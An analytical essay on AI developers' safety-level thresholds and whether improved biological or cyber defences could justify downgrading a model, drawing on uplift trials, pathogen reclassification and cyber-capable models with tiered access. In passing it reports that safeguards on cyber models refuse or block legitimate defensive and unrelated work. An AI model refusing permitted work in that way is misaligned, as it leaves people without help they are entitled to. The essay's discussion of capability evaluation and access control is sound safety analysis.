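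The difference between written and practical work probably does carry over. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, according to a table of published trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They used models of about the same generation as Hong and colleagues' participants did. So the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 has more to do with the kind of work than with the models, and a newer model's high scores on written tests shouldn't count as proof of an equal gain in the laboratory.

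Written trials may also be approaching the limit of the improvement they can measure. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's later model Claude Mythos Preview, gives an average score of 0.27 for the control group in a virology trial and up to 0.68 for people with the model. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4. The two trials set different tasks, so the similar ratios do not mean that the models are equally helpful. With a control score of 0.27, the ratio cannot exceed 3.7, however good the model is. The number of critical failures in people's plans may be a more informative measure. It averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

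### Keeping AI out of the control group

All of these ratios depend on the control group. Anthropic explained that it compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative. But by 2025, a search engine might show an AI summary above its results, and a chatbot might have written the pages below. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that both can influence a control group, and that participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home. This help raises the control group's score and lowers the ratio, so the model looks safer than it is.

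The researchers dealt with this in different ways.

| Trial | What the control group could use | Steps to keep AI out | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Basic internet resources | None described | AI summaries in search results; pages written with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Search engines, databases, textbooks, videos, forums (reading only) | Firewalls on the devices and the network, which also blocked AI summaries; a ban on AI at home | Pages written with AI; four of 76 people reported occasional use of AI |
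| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Ordinary internet search and other sources | A ban on AI models; searches through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary | Pages written with AI; use of AI against the rules |

Hong and colleagues had the strictest controls. They also found that leaving out the four people who admitted using AI changed none of the conclusions.

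Even so, the control group used the internet of 2025 with AI tools blocked, which included every paper, video and forum post added since 2023. Participants also kept whatever they had learned from chatbots in the previous two years. These are small flaws in a comparison with the present-day world minus AI, but they could matter for Anthropic's stated comparison with 2023. Suppose that 5 of the control group's 25 percentage points in the Opus 4 trial came from material that did not exist in 2023. A 2023 control group would then have scored 20 per cent, and the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 3.15, above the limit of 2.8. Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 on inconclusive evidence covered this possibility, but a company that cleared its model at a measured ratio of 2.5 would have risked exceeding the limit.

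To get closer to 2023, researchers could give the control group an archived copy of the web, or record people's scores once and compare every later model with them. Anthropic does something similar with written questions about biological weapons. It uses answers that novices, intermediates and experts gave in the summer of 2024, which later publications can't affect. But the grading also has to stay the same. When Deloitte updated its rubric for the planning trial, Anthropic needed a figure for Sonnet 3.7 under the new rubric (1.53) before it could compare that model with the new ones. The people whose scores were stored may also have been more or less able than those who later test the model.

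Some researchers doubt that this kind of precision is worth pursuing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, argues that uplift is not well defined and that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for it, because regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. It recommends describing in detail how AI helped or misled people. Such descriptions would be useful, but Anthropic's policy did require something close to a go/no-go decision on whether a model could stay at ASL-2, and the company used a ratio to help make it.

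### What could still lower a level

A fixed baseline changes what counts as a reason to lower a model's level. Suppose someone published a guide that let people without any AI score 50 per cent in the planning trial, while people with Opus 4 still scored 63 per cent. The ratio to a present-day control group would fall from 2.5 to about 1.3, and Anthropic could argue for a lower level. If the baseline were instead fixed at the 2023 score, taken here to be the trial's control score of 25 per cent, the ratio would stay at 2.5 and the level would not change. That seems right, since people with the model would be as dangerous as before.

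The ratio might even rise. If people with Opus 4 can also read the guide and now score 75 per cent, the ratio becomes 3, which exceeds the limit of 2.8 even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators could avoid this by keeping the guide from both groups. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether they should, because it limits online resources to 2023 only for the people without the model.

A trial measures only what participants can achieve, so some defences, such as a vaccine stockpile, would not lower anybody's score. A defence affects the results only if it makes an attack harder to carry out, for instance because suppliers start to check their customers and the graders mark down plans that would fail the check.

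Even then, the effect depends on how the researchers obtain the control score. If the new checks halve everyone's score, people with Opus 4 drop to about 32 per cent and a newly recruited control group to about 13 per cent, so the ratio is still 2.5. If the researchers instead use a stored score from 2023, when the checks did not exist, the ratio falls to about 1.3. Anthropic's footnote about measuring risk relative to "the world in 2023" fits the stored score better, since that world had the defences of its time. But its definition of the threshold mentions only online resources. A company that wanted to justify a downgrade by citing improved defences would first have to settle which control score to use.

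For novel weapons, fixing the baseline date does less to keep a model's classification from changing. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the scarcity of human experts as "currently" the main barrier to such weapons. If universities trained thousands more people with the relevant skills, or if another obstacle became more important, a model that replaced one of these experts might no longer meet the description, regardless of what AI models could do in 2023.

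Vaccines and other defences could affect the safeguards that a threshold requires, even if they never affect a trial. In 2025 Anthropic justified ASL-3 safeguards for models above its threshold partly by saying there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". If such an improvement came, the model would still be above the threshold, but part of the argument for the safeguards would no longer hold, and Anthropic would have to rewrite the policy.

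### Easing by amendment

So far, Anthropic has eased its requirements by rewriting the policy. The clearest case is the 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, under which early signs that a model could survive and copy itself were enough for ASL-3. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. Reaching the checkpoint did not automatically bring a model under ASL-3. Anthropic said it would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by then, and would publish an update and start testing for a more demanding threshold, the automation of AI research.

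Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had used the original threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities did not require ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered. This may well be correct, since a model that can break into a deliberately weak server is still far from able to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic raised the threshold because it had changed its mind, not because any defence had improved. A model between the old and new thresholds needs fewer safeguards even though its abilities are the same, so the effect is the same as a downgrade.

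OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split its "model autonomy" category and moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics. Abilities on that list have no thresholds that trigger required safeguards, though OpenAI may move them back as its understanding of the threat improves.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also extended the interval between full tests from three months to six, to leave time for better ones, and dropped the sixfold safety buffer because the science was not good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic argued that catastrophe with known weapons was more likely to come from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards than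 from theft of its weights, and that the few employees capable of stealing them did not significantly affect the risk.

The argument is plausible, but the timing looked suspicious. Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025 and released its first ASL-3 model later that month. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared on the day of the release and points out that such policies are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced models.

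An amendment can also replace the baseline itself. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research after discussing a case in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but something else slows it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might just continue. It now looks for a doubling of the pace relative to both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. That suits a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a model could be responsible for most of the progress in the field and remain below it. This would be impossible if Anthropic compared the world with the model to the world without it.

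Under version 2.2, a change to the policy needed the board's approval, as in 2023, and an entry in the public changelog. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide on their own whether a model was below a threshold, although they had to share the decision with the board. But a policy change did not need a test result. Anthropic would have had to show that Opus 4 was well below the existing threshold to move it to ASL-2, while it only had to give its reasons to redefine the threshold.

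### No recorded downgrade

No confirmed case has come to light of a developer formally lowering the level of a model whose abilities had stayed the same. Anthropic's changelog, which runs from September 2023 to July 2026, lists no model that moved down a level, and its 2025 documents on Opus 4 mention the possibility of a downgrade but do not record one. This evidence is limited because the changelog covers changes to the policy, not decisions about individual models, and a developer could have lowered a model's level in some other document or without announcing it.

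Opus 4 was the obvious candidate for a downgrade, because Anthropic had called its protections provisional and Hong and colleagues later found only modest uplift from models of its generation. But by the time they published, Anthropic had little to gain from lowering the model's level. It had already built the classifiers and more than 100 security controls, and it needed them for newer, more capable models. A developer that replaces its models every few months may rarely find it worthwhile to collect the evidence for relaxing the safeguards on an old one.

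In version 3.4 of its policy, however, Anthropic has since promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, with "equally or more robust measures over time". The details of these protections may change, but a downgrade that weakened them would break the promise unless Anthropic amended the policy again.

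## Biological defences and the reclassification of pathogens

Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories, and biologists have already lowered the grades of pathogens that had not changed. American agencies have done this for West Nile virus, the virus that causes COVID-19, and three species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infects livestock and people. Only the COVID-19 decision owed much to better defences.

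### How a pathogen gets its grade

The United States grades dangerous organisms in several ways. A risk group describes the organism, while a biosafety level is a set of precautions for a laboratory. The select agent list names organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health, and laboratories must register with the government to hold them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes American oversight as a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance.

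The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sorts organisms into risk groups by the disease they cause and the treatments that exist for it.

| Risk group | Effect on healthy adults | Prevention or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No disease | Not needed |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious | Often available |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease | Sometimes available |
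| 4 | Serious or lethal disease | Usually unavailable |

Groups 3 and 4 both contain organisms that kill people. They differ mainly in how much the disease threatens the wider community and whether doctors can prevent or treat it, so a new vaccine or drug can be a reason to move an organism from Group 4 to Group 3.

The risk group is the starting point for choosing a biosafety level. NIH's revised research guidelines (2024) list other factors, including the infectious dose, how the organism spreads, how much of it staff will handle, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. At level 2, staff use ventilated cabinets for procedures that might splash or create a mist. At level 3, they handle the organism only in such cabinets, and air flows into the laboratory so that germs don't drift out.

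The national manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is advisory. Its core principle is to assess the risk of each planned piece of work, so one organism can need different precautions for different jobs. For example, the manual's chapter on individual organisms, *Agent Summary Statements*, recommends level 2 for blood samples from people with HIV and level 3 for large volumes of the virus.

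Existing spread matters because a laboratory accident adds less danger when the pathogen is already widespread. The original SARS virus was no longer spreading widely after July 2003, when health authorities contained its global outbreak. There had been about 8,100 probable cases, about 11 per cent of them fatal. Over the following months, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and one of those infections spread to other people. An escape could have restarted the epidemic, and NIH still puts the virus in group 3.

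### Three reclassifications

| Organism | Who decided | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Nile virus | CDC and NIH for the manual, NIH for the risk group | Biosafety level 3 to 2 in 2020; risk group 3 to 2 in 2024 | About five years to revise the manual; eight months from NIH's proposal to its decision |
| SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus | CDC and NIH | Biosafety level and risk group 3 to 2, December 2024 | Four years and seven months after the first guidance |
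| Three *Brucella* species | The US health and agriculture departments | Removal from the select agent list, January 2025 | Four years and nine months from the first notice to the final rule |

West Nile virus reached the United States in 1999, and laboratories there handled it at level 3. According to Boston University's *West Nile virus Agent Information Sheet*, about 1 in 5 infected people become ill and about 1 in 150 develop severe disease of the nervous system. Roughly a tenth of those with severe disease die, which is about one death per 1,500 infections. The level was later lowered, and the usual explanation is that the virus had settled permanently in the country and the illness was generally mild. Better medicine can't explain the change, because there is no specific treatment.

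The downgrade of West Nile virus resembles the publication of dangerous information more than the arrival of a vaccine. People were no safer from the virus than before, but laboratories added less to the danger because mosquitoes were already spreading it. The downgrade seems reasonable for a biosafety level, since its purpose is to control the danger that the laboratory adds.

The change for West Nile virus took a long time, though few people seem to have objected to it. The manual had been under revision since mid-2015, according to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a presentation by Potts, an NIH biosafety official. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety association ABSA International, notes that level 2 came with the condition that very high concentrations or airborne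 particles get a separate risk assessment. NIH changed the virus's risk group four years after the new manual came out, citing consistency with it. ABSA International's database of national classifications still lists the virus in group 3 for Canada, Germany and Singapore. Some entries may be out of date, but Canada has had West Nile virus for two decades, so agencies that face similar conditions can evidently classify it differently.

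In May 2020 CDC recommended level 3 for SARS-CoV-2 because it did not yet know the virus's properties, and NIH told laboratories to start from risk group 3. NIH's *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2* explains that a group from several agencies later reviewed what scientists had learned about the virus, the population's immunity, and the availability of vaccines and treatments. The agencies then withdrew the stricter guidance on 20 December 2024, according to Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

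This is the closest match to the part of Anthropic's 2023 footnote about better defences. Immunity protects people whether they catch the virus in a laboratory or elsewhere. But much of that immunity came from infection, in a pandemic that killed millions, and part of the downgrade came from learning about the virus. The absolute risk from the disease also remained large, despite the low grade for laboratory work. Using information up to 31 December 2024, WHO still rated the global public health risk from COVID-19 as high, although it noted that the disease's impact was falling.

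The *Brucella* case began on 17 March 2020, when the government asked whether it should remove several organisms from the select agent list. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) reports that 325 of 335 replies supported removing one or more of the *Brucella* species. Government experts met seven times between June and December 2020, but the formal proposal did not appear until January 2024. The final rule followed in December. By law, the health department (HHS) must review the list at least every two years.

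HHS cited low mortality, rare transmission between people, and the availability of treatment. All of this was true well before 2020, and there is still no licensed human vaccine. Many of the people who wrote in gave more weight to the harm done by regulation, arguing that the rules discouraged scientists from entering the field and delayed better tests and vaccines for animals. Since 2018 the law on agricultural agents has required the government to weigh this kind of harm to research. AI safeguards that block legitimate questions about viruses could do similar harm by slowing work on the defences that would later justify relaxing the safeguards.

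Delisting also removed only some of the precautions. Laboratories no longer have to register *Brucella*, but APHIS, the agriculture department's inspection service, confirms in its parallel rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), that it still recommends level 3 containment for laboratory work with the bacteria. Anthropic's footnote did not include a partial step like this.

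### How much a vaccine counts

The agencies have been inconsistent about how good a defence has to be. African horse sickness, a deadly disease that insects carry between horses, came off the list partly because vaccines existed abroad. One critic pointed out that the United States had none. After an outbreak, officials would have to identify the strain and buy a matching vaccine from another country, which could take months. APHIS replied that emergency plans existed and that the virus was hard to spread because it needs both infected animals and the right insects. The difficulty of spreading the virus is a much better reason to relax security than the foreign vaccines, which are a weak defence if they arrive months after an attack.

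HHS kept monkeypox virus on the list because it wanted more data from current outbreaks. One commenter on the strain called clade I had cited an approved vaccine, available drugs, mild illness in people with healthy immune systems and a low risk of casual transmission. The anthrax bacterium is also still listed, despite a licensed vaccine and effective antibiotics. Five of the 11 people who contracted inhalation anthrax from letters containing spores in 2001 died.

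A pathogen's grade can also go up. HHS placed Nipah virus in Tier 1, the most tightly controlled part of the list, because it kills 40 to 100 per cent of the people it infects and can spread from person to person. HHS did this even though nine of the ten comments on the proposal opposed it. It was therefore willing to overrule the people it regulates, which is harder to expect of a company judging its own product.

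The decisions on SARS-CoV-2 and *Brucella* each took more than four and a half years, and most AI models are obsolete by then. A draft policy from August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment*, would move the pathogen risk groups from the main guidelines to supplementary material, which could make them easier and faster to update. The deadline for comments is 19 October 2026, according to CITI Program (2026), a provider of research training.

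### Defences that could count for an AI model

A biological attack can fail because the attackers never obtain the pathogen, health authorities notice the outbreak early, or the disease does little harm once it spreads. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe started at thousands of deaths, so a defence could prevent a catastrophe even if the attack went ahead, provided it kept deaths well below that threshold.

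Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker from acquiring dangerous material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This matters for AI because a model can explain a procedure but cannot supply the material. However, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would buy only from companies that screen. It did not cover buyers who spent their own money. On 5 May 2025 the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

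The select agent rules leave a similar gap. One commenter asked the government to oversee DNA and RNA that people could use to build listed agents. HHS made no change. It acknowledged in the Federal Register that newer technologies are making such agents easier to create, and it promised to review the risk.

Surveillance can detect an outbreak early after a pathogen is released. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are a sixteenth as many infections. Hospitals can report unusual cases, and health agencies can test sewage, but most sewage tests look for particular viruses. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar virus, though few sites did this routinely in 2025. Strict rules can also hinder surveillance. One commenter argued that monkeypox's place on the list could restrict early detection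 through sewage. HHS answered that diagnostic laboratories are exempt as long as they secure, destroy and report positive samples.

Stockpiles of vaccines and drugs limit the harm from an attack. The United States holds smallpox vaccine and anthrax countermeasures, which are useful only if the attacker chooses one of those diseases and the doses reach people in time. For other diseases, the harm depends largely on how quickly manufacturers can adapt a vaccine. They can redesign mRNA vaccines unusually quickly, which makes these vaccines one of the better defences against a new pathogen. In August 2025 HHS weakened that defence by beginning to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

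Cleaner indoor air could limit the spread of many airborne diseases without anyone identifying them first. Buildings can bring in more outside air, filter the air they recirculate, or use ultraviolet light to inactivate germs. Even a partial reduction in transmission compounds with each round of infection. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round. If cleaner air reduces this to 1.4, the tenth round has about 29. In 2023, ASHRAE, the American engineering society for ventilation, published a standard for controlling infectious aerosols, but it is voluntary unless an authority adopts it. Cleaner air would do nothing against a pathogen that spreads through food or insects.

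### Anthropic's claim about defences

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect an "offsetting" improvement in defences. A model above the weapons threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. If ten times as many groups can attempt one, defences have to cut the expected deaths per attempt by 90% to keep the total the same.

By that standard, the claim was sound when Anthropic made it, nine days after the order to rewrite the screening framework, and it remained so through 2025. Sewage sequencing was still small-scale, clean-air standards were mostly optional, and the government had reduced its support for fast vaccines. Some defences improved, but none of these changes came close to reducing harm tenfold.

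Overturning the claim would require evidence that a defence works in practice against people who have the model. To test screening, testers could, with permission from the authorities, use the model to plan purchases of harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences and record how many orders suppliers blocked. The test would need to include suppliers abroad and those outside any voluntary scheme. To test surveillance and stockpiles, governments could run unannounced drills and measure the days until detection and the share of people who received treatment in time. HHS used a similar approach for one group of toxins when it doubled the amount that a laboratory may hold without registering, after reviewing government models of attacks and comparing lethal doses with those of other regulated toxins.

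The evidence would also have to cover every kind of weapon that the threshold covers. Anthropic's threshold combined biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and vaccines don't protect people from nerve agents. Even if a country had excellent defences against epidemics, the model would still need ASL-3 because it could help people make chemical weapons. One solution would be to set a separate threshold for each kind of weapon and relax only the safeguards that concern biology.

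Attackers can also switch to whatever the defences don't cover. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of success with one pathogen and a 0.8 per cent chance with another. A new vaccine cuts the first figure to 0.1 per cent. If the group knows about the vaccine, it chooses the other pathogen, and its chance of success falls only from 1 to 0.8 per cent. An evaluator who tested the vaccine against the first pathogen alone would report a 90 per cent reduction in risk when the true reduction was 20 per cent.

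### Novel pathogens

Many defences depend on recognising the threat. Screening software compares orders with known sequences, stockpiles hold vaccines for known diseases, and the select agent list consists of named organisms and toxins. One commenter told HHS that a list is no longer adequate for unknown and engineered agents. HHS replied that the law requires it to keep a list, but that it may add more tiers at the next review.

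Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this weakness and reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools for protein design could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After developers updated the software, it still missed about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The update improved defence, but it came only because researchers looked for the problem before an attacker exploited it.

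The objection is weaker for the threshold that led to ASL-3. Anthropic was mainly worried about people with little training, who would have more to gain from copying a known weapon than from inventing one, so defences against known pathogens are the right kind of evidence for that threshold. They count for much less at Anthropic's next threshold, which in version 2.2 concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes, for example in designing novel weapons. A vaccine might therefore justify relaxing the protections against novices but not the stricter protections against expert teams. Cleaner air and broad sequencing could matter at both thresholds, since they don't require anyone to know the pathogen in advance.

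NIH makes a similar distinction. It put SARS-CoV-2 in group 2, but told laboratories to consider separately any genetic changes that affect how the virus spreads or responds to treatment, and any new variants that scientists have not yet characterised. HHS goes further with viruses made by adding genes for the original SARS virus's harmful traits to SARS-CoV-2. These have been on the select agent list since November 2021 and stayed there when the ordinary virus moved down.

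### Accidents and adversaries

A frozen pathogen changes little from year to year, so an agency can take its time studying it and apply the result to every laboratory that holds it. Pathogens in the wild do change. Whooping cough cases in the United States fell by more than 99 per cent after vaccination began in the 1940s, but the bacterium still circulates because immunity wanes and some strains may evade the vaccine. Biologists therefore treat a strain that has changed in an important way as a new case.

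That approach is harder to apply to an AI model. Even without a new release from the developer, users can connect a model to new tools, find better ways to prompt it or, if they have the weights, train it further. The six-monthly tests in version 2.2 partly allowed for such changes. But a defence that worked against people with the model in January might fail against people with the same model and better tools in December, so a downgrade would need an expiry date as well as a test.

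Biosafety levels also deal mostly with accidents, but the precautions for an AI model must withstand attackers who look for gaps and may use the model to find them. The select agent list is the better precedent in this respect, because Congress created it with bioterrorism in mind. When APHIS delisted African horse sickness virus, it considered both how deadly the virus was and whether anyone was likely to use it as a weapon.

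Laboratories have local biosafety committees, a second layer of protection that AI developers mostly lack. After NIH downgraded SARS-CoV-2, UCLA's committee still required precautions beyond ordinary level 2 for experiments with the virus outside living animals. The national grade was a minimum, and people who knew the particular laboratory could require more. When a developer lowers a model's level, no comparable committee can add precautions for each customer, and some customers may be the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

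Mistakenly lowering a model's level is also harder to reverse than mistakenly delisting a pathogen. If HHS finds that it delisted a bacterium too soon, it can restore the rules, although more laboratories may hold samples by then. A developer cannot recover stolen weights, and someone who stole them while defences were strong could still have them when the vaccines expire.

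## Cyber defences, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Defences against cyberattacks can improve much faster than defences against epidemics. A new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach millions of people, but a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within days and send the fix, called a patch, to every user over the internet. AI models can also do much of this work, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for developers, who can fix them before anyone exploits them. In biology, knowing how to make a virus is much less useful for protecting people from it.

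Anthropic allowed for this in version 2.2 of its policy, in May 2025. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks but listed them among the abilities that Anthropic would keep assessing. Anthropic wrote that a stricter standard for such abilities might prove unnecessary, for example "because of the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes". A model's usefulness to defenders could therefore keep it from needing ASL-3 safeguards in the first place, whereas under the 2023 footnote better defences could lower the level of a model that had already reached ASL-3.

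But a model that can find every flaw in a hospital's software makes the hospital safer only after someone has run it, checked its findings, written the patches and installed them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave selected defenders early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, and there is now some evidence of how many of these steps people complete.

### Claude Mythos Preview

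Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public, in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026). The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to search their code for flaws and test their systems with simulated attacks, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to pay for this. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to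 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The institute reported that the model completed the full attack in 3 of 10 runs in April and 6 of 10 in May. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the true success rate had not changed. The scores also measure only capability, so better real-world defences would not lower them, because the simulated networks stay the same while engineers patch real ones.

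Judging whether Mythos Preview made anyone safer requires counting repairs. Some repairs came quickly. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. After a month, the project's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

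Repair was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change and which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's broader count, published in October, included at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners had found between April and July and 5,500 more from its own open-source scans, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the figures came from only 33 organisations, and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches. A less favourable count by the security company VulnCheck, published in November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 fixes in Anthropic's public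 list of open-source flaws.

| What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| October: verified flaws from 33 organisations and Anthropic's own scans | About 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
| November: valid open-source flaws on the public list that Anthropic had reported | 5,083 | 217 | About 4% |

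The rows cover different software and severity levels, so they do not form a trend. One patch can fix several flaws, and some developers fix flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck's headline comparison, 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, makes the record look worse than it is because Anthropic had not yet checked most of those findings. Still, the public list grew by 4,613 entries between September and November while the number of fixes rose by only 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

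There are too few people to check reports and write patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Companies that own their code can patch it faster. Business customers of a scanning tool that runs on an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

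Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can only include patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 were still open in May, so the true average is almost certainly longer.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. In June 2026 it launched a successor in two versions that share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to an older model that cannot complete the most dangerous ones, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.

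The release of Fable 5 was not a downgrade, because the underlying model was more capable than Mythos Preview and Anthropic relied on better safeguards to release it, without claiming that the world's software had become hard enough to attack. In May, Anthropic had made a general release conditional on "far stronger safeguards". On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet, and a week later it launched Fable 5.

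Anthropic has since widened access by controlling who uses the model and what they get back. In August it began to offer Mythos 5 inside security tools that return only a finished product, such as a suggested patch or an alert, so customers cannot instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. In October the company introduced three tiers for security professionals:

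- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks.
- The Red Team tier adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them, and only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations that test safety-critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

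Anthropic can vet users and let defenders start work while the model stays at its safety level. The model's safeguards then do less to slow the defences that might later justify relaxing them.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates dangerous cyber abilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. It was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's earlier models had reached High at most, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model.

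OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. It can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems are those that engineers have made difficult to attack.

This definition matters for downgrades because whether a model meets it depends on the state of defences. If engineers make hardened systems much harder to attack, the same model could fall below the threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses 2021 as its comparison date, but this definition gives no date for "hardened", so the word most naturally means hardened by the standards at the time of assessment. OpenAI does not discuss the possibility that better defences could bring a model below the threshold.

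Only part of the evidence against Astra could change in this way. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, and its score would stay the same however much real software improved. But specialists also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. If they repeated the test in a year on up-to-date software, the same model might fail.

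Some test results suggest that strong enough protection is possible. *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it said that in tests no model had succeeded against a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. But GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, so ordinary protection is often not enough.

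### Access to Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available but at first reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that these testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

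Other defenders apply through Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, which had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. One tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals for common defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. The other, Daybreak Red, gives approved organisations specialised models for advanced research and simulated attacks.

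The two tiers differ greatly for the most sensitive work. In August OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with ordinary access and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Red, completed 95 per cent. In November OpenAI added a stronger model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, for finding flaws and developing fixes.

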